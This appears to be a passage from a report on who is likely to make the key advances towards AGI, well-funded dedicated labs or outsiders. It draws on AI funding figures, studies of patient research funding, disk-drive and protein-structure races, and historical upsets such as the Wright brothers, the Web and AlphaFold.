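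Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said he feels no immediate pressure to make hasty decisions about earning money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which was testing adverts and, as of March 2026, expected to lose $14 billion that year. But DeepMind gave up its independence in exchange for this security. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion so that DeepMind could leave Google. Their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, without success.

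Google's profits also paid for Google Brain, whose researchers had time, chips and permission to publish. Those conditions are close to ideal for finding a key idea, but a team outside the dedicated AGI projects that needs a very large budget has to convince managers who already have a profitable business to protect.

### Outside investors

OpenAI started as a non-profit. Its founders announced in 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, explaining that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff in the coming years. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

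*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) cites an estimate that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. Donations could have paid for that, but hardly for all the experiments and staff as well, let alone for GPT-4. The move to investor funding probably helped OpenAI make the first demonstration when it did, and it was essential for staying competitive afterwards.

The sums are now far larger. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November it raised another $81.3 billion in a record initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off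 the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Investors pay this much partly because Anthropic's sales have grown so fast. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of only $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because notes that lenders could exchange for Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company did.

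A company that relies on investors has to keep persuading them. In early November 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI was falling short of its fundraising targets. Four days later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a new round. Anthropic has less room to cut back if its sales disappoint. A draft of its prospectus listed $518 billion of compute commitments, most of which it cannot cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

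Some investors will wait without seeing any sales. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after he left OpenAI, says it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. A company that improves translations would be very unlikely to get such terms. Investors who hope for AGI will pay for a small chance of an enormous return, so they favour dedicated projects and give ambitious outside teams a reason to become dedicated projects themselves.

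### A trading firm's own money

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang Wenfeng co-founded. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares, and by 2021 it was managing more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. It spent around 1 billion yuan, or $150 million, on a computing cluster that eventually had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. When Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, he already had more computing power than almost any other new AI company.

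Liang said that venture capitalists were a poor match for DeepSeek because they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stake. With High-Flyer's backing, DeepSeek could put research first. It published its methods and released its models' parameters. Liang argued that secrecy would give only a temporary advantage, and that publishing helped attract good researchers.

An outsider's resources can end up in a dedicated project, as High-Flyer's did. It had built up its staff and chips while trading shares, and Liang could redirect them to AGI without asking a board of outside investors. Other trading firms and technology billionaires could do the same, but few private fortunes would last long at today's prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about as much on compute and infrastructure every day and a half as High-Flyer's cluster had cost.

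### Governments

Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on it over ten years. The project aimed to build computers that reasoned by applying logical rules to stored facts and could eventually hold conversations and translate. Engineers built working machines but did not achieve the larger aims, and ordinary computers were improving so quickly that hardly anyone wanted specialised ones.

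The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its leader, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulation of a human brain was possible within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow approach and its management, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain maps and useful software, but did not simulate a human brain.

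The United States made a similar attempt through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. Levin and Maas say the initiative's goal was what people would now call AGI, and argue that DARPA started before anyone understood what AGI would require.

In all three cases, officials chose an approach early and committed to it for about ten years. Such a plan is hard to abandon, even when most experts have lost faith in it. But these cases are well-known disappointments, not a fair sample of public research. Governments have had more success when they funded modest projects.

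According to Andrew Ng's *The Unlikely Roots of Large Language Models*, American intelligence agencies funded research on translation and speech recognition for decades because they had to deal with large amounts of foreign text and speech. Ng, who founded Google Brain, thinks this funding is why so many breakthroughs in language processing, including attention and the transformer, came from work on translation. DARPA also funded some of his early deep-learning research at Stanford, which he says led directly to Google Brain.

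Ng's account is a short letter, not a study. Google, not the intelligence agencies, paid for the transformer, and it would have wanted better translations whatever the agencies did. Still, the agencies helped create a field full of skilled people who had no interest in AGI and who found key ideas that the three big programmes had missed.

Current government plans could help either dedicated AGI projects or outsiders. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. If universities and ordinary companies get a good share of the computing time, they will be able to test ideas they can't afford to test now.

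### Do patient funders get more breakthroughs?

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He spent almost all the money on it anyway, though he would have lost his funding if he had not had strong results within about four years. The method worked, and in 2007 it won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

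*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines whether scientists make more discoveries when their funders tolerate failure. It studies the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds people instead of projects. HHMI typically appoints scientists for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who fail it get two more years of money while they look for another funder. A typical NIH grant lasts about three years and covers a specific project, and its reviewers are less forgiving.

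Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on funders such as the NIH. HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of its funding. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

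| Effect of an HHMI appointment | Change |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | +55% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Papers less successful than any the scientist had published before | +35% |

The increase in flops suggests that HHMI's scientists took more risks. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, we would expect them to have fewer flops. Their papers also covered newer topics and had less in common with their own earlier work. But the benefits took four or five years to appear, so anyone judging the programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference.

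The study cannot fully separate the effect of patient funding from the effect of more funding. HHMI's scientists had larger budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. HHMI's judges may also be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. All the scientists in the study were exceptional, so the same terms might do much less for an average researcher.

With those reservations, the result probably carries over to key ideas in AI. Azoulay and colleagues mention two studies of companies with similar findings. One found that start-ups were more innovative if their investors tolerated failure, and the other that corporate laboratories produced more influential patents when their heads had more long-term pay. The sums are also realistic for AI research. The average NIH grant of this kind was $225,000 a year in 2007, enough to rent eight H100s for a year with $85,000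 left over.

In one version of the simple race, outsiders had a 50% chance of finding a key idea before ten dedicated projects. If patient grants doubled the outsiders' rate, as HHMI's nearly doubled the number of top papers, their chance would rise to 67%. This estimate is optimistic, since no funder could find enough exceptional people to double the rate of a whole field. A dedicated project could also find the idea before the grants had any effect, since four years is a long wait in AI.

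Long-term grants would barely improve an outsider's chance of building the first finished system. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute spent almost $700 million a year on all its work, which would pay for only one or two training runs for leading AI models.

### When does AGI become a matter of spending?

The US government could have spent 40% of the country's income on nuclear weapons in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know what to build. By 1942 they did, so the government could divide the work into separate problems, such as how to enrich uranium and how to shape the explosives, and hire thousands of people to solve them at the same time.

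Levin and Maas use this example to argue that research on AGI may go through a similar change. They call the number of people who can usefully work on a problem at once its "surface area". When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few ideas that have to come in order, and extra money makes little difference. Once it is large enough, research enters a stage they call the "runway", when a huge engineering effort could finish the work within several years.

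Before the runway, it makes sense to spread money widely. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and each approach has a 1% chance of containing the key idea. Giving $1 million to each of a hundred approaches would yield a 63% chance of finding it, while a single project that spent everything on five approaches would have a 5% chance. One large organisation could run all hundred approaches itself, but it would have to keep funding 95 that its managers considered less promising than their top five. Small grants also reach people who are not trying to build AGI, so outsiders have their best chance at this stage.

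When the remaining work is expensive, concentrating the funding makes success more likely. If the work costs at least $100 million, a hundred teams with $1 million each have no chance, while one team with the whole sum may well succeed. That team would by then be a dedicated project.

Levin and Maas also consider the possibility that there is no runway because, as in Bostrom's scenario, everything else is ready before somebody finds the last idea. That idea could come from another field, and a vast budget would never help much. They think this is unlikely because other major scientific projects, such as the Moon landings and the Human Genome Project, needed a lot of engineering even after scientists understood the basic problem.

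### Does 2026 look like the runway?

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that AI had probably not reached the runway. Almost no leading laboratory had said it knew how to build AGI, and none was getting billions of dollars a year. Since then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company is ["confident we know how to build AGI"](), and Anthropic has raised $146 billion in about six months.

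 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Altman's remark as one of several confident forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who also have shares to sell.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak. Levin and Maas put that share at $80 billion a year in 2020, and it would be roughly $125 billion now. A single company has now raised more than that in half a year, though it will spend the money over a longer period. Levin and Maas had assumed that only a few rich governments could afford such an effort. They seem to have overlooked how much people would pay for an unfinished AGI. An unfinished atomic bomb is worthless, but Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from its models in six months.

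Funding is a less reliable sign of the runway than Levin and Maas expected. They suggested that if a laboratory suddenly attracted far more money, it had probably found a way to turn money into progress towards AGI. But somebody may buy Anthropic shares simply because they expect companies to keep paying for help with programming, and they could be right about that even if they are wrong about AGI.

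Levin and Maas list other signs that do not depend on what investors believe:

- **How results depend on resources.** Scaling laws give a rough answer for language models, although they do not predict when a model will become an AGI.
- **How much of the work is capital spending.** Chips and data centres now take up a very large part of developers' budgets, and money can buy more of them.
- **How quickly researchers get feedback.** They can check a program or a calculation within seconds, but it may take months to find out whether an AI has managed a long project well.
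- **Whether there is a list of problems that would add up to AGI.** Nobody has published one that most researchers accept. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in 2025 suggests that at least one item on such a list might need a new idea.

The first two signs look much stronger than they did in 2020, the third is mixed and the fourth is still weak. So 2026 resembles the runway more than the stage before it, but developers could still be missing something that money cannot reliably buy, as DARPA was in 1983. If nothing is missing, a dedicated project will almost certainly finish the first system. Otherwise, an outsider could supply the key idea, and the projects would have the money to use it within months.

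### Does money for AGI help other researchers or hold them back?

Investment in AGI probably takes little money directly from other AI research. Most people who bought Anthropic's shares would otherwise have bought shares in another company, not funded a university's work on medical images. But the supply of researchers and chips grows slowly, so dedicated projects with much more to spend can outbid everyone else for both.

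DeepMind spent £473 million on staff in 2019, and many of its leading researchers earned £1 million or more a year, according to ITPro. Few universities could compete with that. DeepMind's accounts show academic donations and sponsorships of only £3.9 million in 2024, about 0.3% of its income, down from £14.4 million the year before.

Dedicated projects help outsiders far more through what they sell. A biologist or a small software company can now rent a model that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. For a while, investors covered much of the cost of providing these models. Anthropic spent about $2.70 in 2025 for every dollar it received from customers, though a lot of that went to research for future models. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1.04 per dollar received, so customers now cover nearly all of its spending.

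The AI tools that dedicated projects sell should raise outsiders' chances of finding a key idea, because they speed up programming and experiments in every field. They are less useful for building a rival system. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models to develop competing ones. The dedicated projects also use their own models, often before outsiders can, so the tools may speed them up at least as much as they speed up outsiders.

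A fall in AGI funding would reverse some of these effects. If five of the ten projects in the simple race ran out of money, an outsider's chance of being first would rise from 17% to 29%, and the average wait would grow from about eight years to 14. Some of the laid-off researchers would join universities and ordinary companies, and chips would become cheaper, which would help outsiders further. But Google's profits could keep DeepMind running, and it might hire the best of those researchers first.

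## What do earlier technology races show about who wins, and when?

The success rates in the race model are made up, but there are real data on who came first in some earlier races. Economists have studied a few industries and sciences in which they could observe most of the competitors, and historians have written at length about the most famous upsets. Nearly all of this evidence is about the first finished product or result, so it is less useful for determining who had the key idea.

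### Leaders and followers in disk drives

Disk drive manufacturers spent decades trying to store more data in less space. Progress toward that goal is easy to measure, so it is usually clear who was ahead and by how much. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that the firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after allowing for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance, and for firms entering and leaving the industry.

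*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this might happen. If the leader brings out a better drive, many of its buyers would otherwise have bought the leader's old one, whereas a follower's better drive takes customers from everybody else. The post suggests that if AI works the same way, we should expect a close race instead of one developer far in front.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the same industry between 1981 and 1998, when manufacturers were moving from 5.25-inch drives to 3.5-inch ones. Established firms switched later than newcomers. Switching early would cannibalise sales of their old drives, but waiting might let newcomers take the market. Their costs might also have been higher or lower than a newcomer's. Igami modelled the firms' decisions and used the data to estimate how much each factor mattered.

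In a 2013 draft of the study, Igami estimated that cannibalisation explained at least 51% of the gap in timing. The established firms moved later than the newcomers even though they had strong reasons to move first and could develop the new drives much more cheaply.

Google was in a similar position in 2019. It had the transformer, but a chatbot that answered questions directly might have cost it some of its income from search adverts. The risk to existing income can therefore make a profitable outsider slow to build a finished system, even when it has the key idea.

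In other studies, leaders do better. *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, a master's thesis (Wu, 2011), compares improvements in disk capacity between 2005 and 2010. In all seven parts of the market, firms with above-average capacity added more than the rest. Among makers of 2.5-inch laptop drives, for example, they added 76 gigabytes a quarter, compared with 40 for the others. But measuring progress in gigabytes favours the leaders. A firm that goes from 1,000 gigabytes to 1,150 adds more than one that goes from 500 to 600, though its drives improve by a smaller percentage.

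The age of the technology may explain some of the disagreement. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997, finds that small firms sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation of drives but license their inventions to others in mature generations, where the leaders tend to stay ahead.

*A Statistical Analysis of Corporate Technological Leadership Historically*, a much broader study, also found that leaders are hard to dislodge. It uses American patents since 1890 from 284 of the largest American and European industrial firms. Followers caught up fastest in the fields that were advancing fastest, but even there the leaders usually kept part of their lead. The list of leading firms changed little except over longer periods. Since the sample contains only very large firms, it cannot show how often a small newcomer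 overtook all of them.

The disk-drive firms all wanted to sell disk drives, so their race resembles the one between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than the one between those companies and outsiders. Lerner also found that the difference between leaders and followers was smaller when many firms were entering the industry. If AGI is similar, knowing who is ahead will be less useful for predicting who makes the next advance when there are many projects.

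### How much depends on luck?

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries that seem to have only one discoverer would have had several if the others had not stopped work when they saw the first one in print.

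The law professor Mark Lemley made a similar case about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), arguing that two or more teams came up with almost every important invention at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for instance, filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says only that this has "often" happened. That caution is sensible, because anyone who collects simultaneous discoveries will find many, whether or not they are typical.

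The simple race model doesn't easily explain near-ties. With ten dedicated projects, the first success in that model takes about eight years on average, and the second takes about nine more if the teams learn nothing from each other. When two teams succeed within months of each other after decades of failure, it is more likely that something every team needed, such as a lighter engine or a faster chip, had only just become available.

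If so, an extra project may affect who wins more than when. Suppose a missing ingredient appears and five equally good teams, one of them an outsider, are ready to use it. Each is equally likely to finish at any time in the following year, so the outsider has a 20% chance of being first. Adding a dedicated project as a sixth team cuts that chance to 17% but brings the first success forward by only about nine days on average.

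The best evidence on luck comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They have to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive's dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see another's.

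In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team did, and the archive released Irvine's structure two months before Leiden's. The Irvine team's paper appeared in *Science*, and the Leiden team's appeared in a more specialised journal.

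Hill and Stein describe the results of such races as "highly unpredictable". Winners and losers had similar records and did work of similar quality. Teams from the world's top 50 universities had a slight advantage. Hill and Stein's figures imply that they won about 55% of the time, compared with an average of 49% for all teams. The losing paper still received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

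Both teams in these races had finished their work, so luck with editors and reviewers could decide the order. Resources and skill presumably mattered more in determining which teams finished. Close finishes were also less common than Merton's argument might suggest. Only about 5% of the projects in the archive were in a race of this kind, though that figure leaves out teams that gave up earlier.

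If an outsider and several dedicated projects were all within months of building an AGI, nobody could predict the winner with much confidence. But luck would help only groups that were already that close, and a university group with a brilliant idea but only eight chips would not be that close.

### Does competition make research faster?

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein use the same archive to study how competition affects speed and quality. For each of 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had solved before, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts available in advance, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

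| Compared with low-potential proteins, high-potential ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Were in a race with another team | About 10% of the time instead of 6% |
| Took less time from data collection to deposit | About 2½ months, or 11% |
| Had structures of lower quality | 0.7 standard deviations |

Even if important proteins are harder to work on, that seems to explain little of the drop in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, a fair guide to difficulty, the drop shrank by only about a tenth. In an experiment, they also described imaginary projects to scientists in several fields. Those who read that a project had a lot of competition expected to work faster and do fewer checks.

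The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. When the researchers compared projects by the same lead scientist, the quality difference remained but the speed difference was no longer statistically significant. Even the larger estimate of the speed difference is only 11%, and it covers only the last stage of the work. For AGI, this suggests that adding projects to an already crowded race may affect the first finished system more by lowering its quality than by changing when it arrives.

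Some of the hurry may also come from overestimating the risk of being beaten. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%. In the archive, the rate was about 3%. If AGI developers make the same mistake, they may cut corners to beat competitors who are further behind than they think.

About a fifth of the new structures came from structural genomics groups, which received public money to cover as many types of protein as possible. Most never published a paper about the structures they solved. These groups cared less about beating other teams, and Hill and Stein found a weaker link between a protein's importance and poor quality in the groups' work.

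These groups are roughly equivalent to outsiders, because they solved the same kind of problem for a different reason. They were first to solve 4,219 of the 20,434 structures, but mostly where few others were trying. Only 3% of their projects were in a race, compared with 8% for everyone else. At least half of the proteins they solved had no earlier papers about them, while the median for other teams' proteins was three. Similarly, an outsider's best chance of finding a key idea for AGI may be in a subject that the dedicated projects have neglected. Ten more projects on the same popular approach would barely reduce that chance.

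### Do people from distant fields have an advantage?

Some companies post problems they cannot solve on a website called InnoCentive and offer a prize for the answer. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms' laboratories. The site had as many as 80,000 registered users. On average, about 240 of them read the details of a problem and ten sent in a solution. The firms awarded prizes for 49 problems, or 30%.

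The researchers asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. They estimated that each additional point toward 7 raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

The estimate is shaky. Its margin of error runs from about zero to 6.6%, and the result was not significant by the usual standards when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. Women were also more likely to win, which the researchers attribute to women's exclusion from the core of many scientific professions. This effect was larger, but only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

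How firms chose the problems matters more. Their own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. Suppose a laboratory solves 90 of its 100 problems itself and posts the other ten. Those ten are the ones its specialists are worst at, so a physicist may well do better on them than another chemist would, even if physicists are no better at chemistry overall.

The typical successful outsider seems to have been a specialist in another subject who already had a useful tool. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for losers, and nearly three-quarters of them built on a solution that they or somebody else already had. People with fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win.

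Jeppesen and Lakhani compare this with the search for a way to measure longitude at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable method. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building a clock that was accurate enough. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, had been sure that the answer would come from astronomy.

In both cases, people from other fields could help because someone had specified exactly what would count as a solution. AGI developers could do the same for parts of their work. For example, they might offer a prize for a memory method that passes a certain test, and a database engineer might win it. Writing a two-page description of everything an AGI has to do would be much harder. The evidence is therefore stronger that outsiders can supply key ideas for stubborn problems than that they can build a whole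 system.

### Three famous upsets

People who expect a surprise winner often mention aircraft, the World Wide Web or protein structure prediction. In each case, most experts would not have picked the successful team a few years earlier.

| Team | Aim | Funding | Distance from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur and Orville Wright | A powered aircraft that a pilot could control | About $1,000 of their own money | Bicycle makers without a university education |
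| Samuel Langley | A powered aircraft that could carry a pilot | About $70,000, mostly from the US War Department | A well-known scientist who had studied flight since the 1880s |
| Tim Berners-Lee at CERN | Keeping track of information at a physics laboratory | His salary and a computer | A programmer from outside hypertext research |
| Xanadu | A worldwide library of linked documents | Reportedly about $5 million from Autodesk, after years with little money | Its founder invented the word "hypertext" |
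| AlphaFold | Predicting protein structures | Google's profits | An AI company that hired some protein specialists |
| Established prediction groups | Predicting protein structures | Mostly research grants | Specialists, some with decades of experience |

**Aircraft.** In 1896 Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model aircraft for about a kilometre. Two years later the War Department gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a person. He concentrated on power, and his team produced a 52-horsepower engine. The full-size aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December.

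The Wrights made their first powered flights nine days after the second crash, with an engine of only about 12 horsepower. They had decided early on that the main unsolved problem was control, and spent three years flying gliders before they added an engine. When published figures on wing lift turned out to be unreliable, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

In 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian to ask what was known about flight, and it sent him several papers and a reading list that included Langley's work. Langley's project may have made the Wrights' success slightly more likely, though he was their best-funded rival.

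The Wrights probably brought powered flight forward by only a few years. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a powered aircraft in Paris in 1906, before most Europeans believed the reports about the Wrights. He was not wholly independent of them, because news of their gliders had reached France in 1903 and encouraged inventors there.

**The Web.** In 1960, Ted Nelson began work on what became Xanadu, a planned worldwide system of documents. Links would work in both directions and never break, readers could compare versions side by side, and authors would receive a small payment whenever somebody quoted them. The software company Autodesk backed the project in 1988 and dropped it in 1992, before it was finished.

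In March 1989 Berners-Lee proposed a much simpler system for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Thousands of people worked there, many for only a year or two, and information about their experiments got lost when they left. His manager wrote "vague but exciting" on the proposal. By the end of 1990 Berners-Lee had a working browser and server, and in 1991 he released the software to people outside CERN.

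The Web's links went in one direction and broke whenever somebody moved a page. This design made the system far easier to build, because the owner of one page could link to another without asking anyone or updating a central record. Hypertext specialists were not impressed, and in 1991 the organisers of their main conference rejected a paper on the Web, though they let Berners-Lee demonstrate it.

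Other outsiders were close behind. Also in 1991, programmers at the University of Minnesota released Gopher, a system of linked menus built to share information around the campus. It was more popular than the Web for a while. In early 1993 the university said it would charge some users, and a few weeks later CERN made the Web's software free for everyone. Without Berners-Lee, the internet would probably still have gained a widely used system for linking information in the early 1990s, and it probably would not have been Xanadu.

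**Protein structures.** Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so scientists have long tried to predict it from the protein's chemical sequence. Every two years since 1994, they have compared their methods in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose structures other scientists have solved but not yet published, so contestants cannot look up the answers.

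DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018 with AlphaFold and won. It won again in 2020 with a completely redesigned version.

| | AlphaFold | Next-best group |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: accurate predictions, out of 43 difficult protein sections | 24 | 14 |
| 2018: organisers' score | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| 2020: organisers' score | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| 2020: typical error in the position of the protein's backbone, in ångströms | 0.96 | 2.8 |

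(The organisers' score adds up how far a group's predictions were above average. It covers different proteins in each contest, so 244.0 and 68.3 are not comparable. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, slightly less than the width of a typical atom.)

On another measure, which runs from 0 to 100, the winner's median score for the hardest proteins rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The organisers regarded predictions scoring around 90 as roughly as good as experimental results. In July 2021 DeepMind gave researchers access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026).

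DeepMind relied heavily on other people's work to build AlphaFold. Academics had discovered that two parts of a protein that tend to change together as it evolves are probably close to each other in the folded shape. AlphaFold used this finding and learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had spent half a century filling. The 2020 version also used attention, which began as a method for translation.

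The established groups soon partly caught up. In July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its method, a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Its designers had seen DeepMind's brief presentation of AlphaFold seven months earlier, so this was not an independent discovery. But their success suggests that the specialists already had a basic understanding of the problem and had lacked only a few ideas and some engineering effort.

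### Two kinds of outsider

The Wrights and AlphaFold's designers came from outside the profession, but they had the same goal as their rivals. In the terms this report uses for AGI, both ran dedicated projects, as did John Harrison and everyone who entered a contest on InnoCentive.

Berners-Lee counts as an outsider here because he set out to solve CERN's problem with lost documents and ended up with something that a dedicated project had been pursuing for thirty years. He did not stay an outsider for long, since by the time he named the system the World Wide Web in 1990, he was thinking well beyond CERN. A company that stumbled on a very general AI would probably change its plans too.

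The first group shows that a new or unlikely team can beat famous ones. If that is common, the first AGI might come from a small dedicated project instead of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But these cases give almost no evidence about whether the number of dedicated projects helps or hurts people with other aims. AlphaFold could even suggest that those people are less likely to succeed, since DeepMind was a dedicated AGI project that beat specialists in their own subject.

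The Web is therefore the only one of the three cases that bears directly on the question, and it differs from AGI in two important ways. First, Berners-Lee could build the first version alone on one good computer, so he did not need a large budget. Second, he succeeded partly by leaving out the hardest features. Nelson has never accepted that the Web is what he was trying to build, and Berners-Lee would have failed if he had needed to build all of Xanadu's features.

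An outsider might win in the same way if people judge AI by what they use. A company could release a simple system that does most office work, and people might stop caring whether it meets any definition of AGI. But if the winner is the first system to pass a fixed test of all ten mental abilities, an outsider could not win by leaving out the hard ones.

People with another aim have come first in other cases too. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs were preparing a large radio antenna to measure the Milky Way when they picked up a faint hiss from every direction. They checked the equipment and removed some pigeons from the antenna, but the hiss remained. A group at Princeton, less than an hour's drive away, was building a receiver to look for this signal, which is radiation left over from the early universe. Penzias and Wilson won a Nobel Prize for finding it.

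That discovery resembles a key idea more than a finished system. Penzias and Wilson did not know what they had found until they heard about the Princeton group, whose theory explained it. A dedicated project can therefore help an outsider by recognising the importance of something the outsider would otherwise treat as a nuisance.

### Why famous cases are misleading

Cases like these are easy to recall because they are surprising. Few people tell the story of a well-funded team that set out to do something and did it first. CERN itself is an example. Physicists had been looking for a particle called the Higgs boson for decades, and CERN spent more than four billion Swiss francs on a collider, partly to find it. Its main rival, a less powerful American collider called the Tevatron, shut down in 2011. In July 2012 two teams at CERN announced on the same day that they had found the particle.

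CERN's discovery of the particle should count for as much as its invention of the Web as evidence about who wins scientific races. Hardly anyone would cite the discovery as a lesson, because nearly everyone had expected CERN to win if the particle existed. People who write about innovation have far more to say about the Web, which is one of the best-known surprise wins.

Selective memory can make outsiders seem much more likely to win than they are. Suppose outsiders won 100 of 1,000 technology races. If people remember half of the surprising wins but only one in twenty of the expected ones, they will remember 50 wins by outsiders and 45 by favourites. Outsiders will seem to have won more than half the races, when they won a tenth.

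People also forget most of the outsiders who lost, including many amateurs who tried to build aircraft before 1903. Suppose 200 amateurs each had a 0.4% chance of being first, and Langley had a 20% chance. The amateurs as a group would then be four times as likely as Langley to win, but Langley would still be the best individual to bet on.

A fair sample would have to start with a list of goals written down in advance, including those that nobody reached. Old research plans, prize announcements and surveys of experts would be good sources. For each goal, a researcher would record every team that might plausibly have reached it, along with the team's stated aim at the time, its size and its funding. The researcher would also have to decide beforehand whether the winner was the team with the key idea or the one with the first finished system, to avoid choosing whichever made the better story.

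Some of the studies above meet part of this standard. The problems on InnoCentive were public before anybody solved them, and Jeppesen and Lakhani include the 117 that did not produce a winner. Hill and Stein could see teams that finished second and never published. But everyone who sent a solution to InnoCentive was trying to solve the posted problem, and both teams in each protein race were trying to find the same structure. A scientist who solved an InnoCentive problem while working on something else would not appear in the data unless they saw the advert.

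Nobody appears to have assembled a sample that would show how often people with another aim beat dedicated projects, or whether this happens less often when there are more dedicated projects. Testing the second question would also require separating the effect of the extra projects from the reason they exist. For example, many inventors took up aviation around 1900 partly because lighter engines had made flight look possible, and those engines were available to everyone, including people with other aims.

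## Could the dedicated projects all be following the wrong approach?

Samuel Langley concentrated on building a powerful engine, although the main unsolved problem in flight was control. If ten more teams had copied him, they would probably have crashed too, and the Wright brothers would still have been first. The dedicated AGI projects could be making a similar mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all scaling up language models by training them with more and more compute and data. Each new project of this kind adds a serious competitor only if scaling can lead to AGI.

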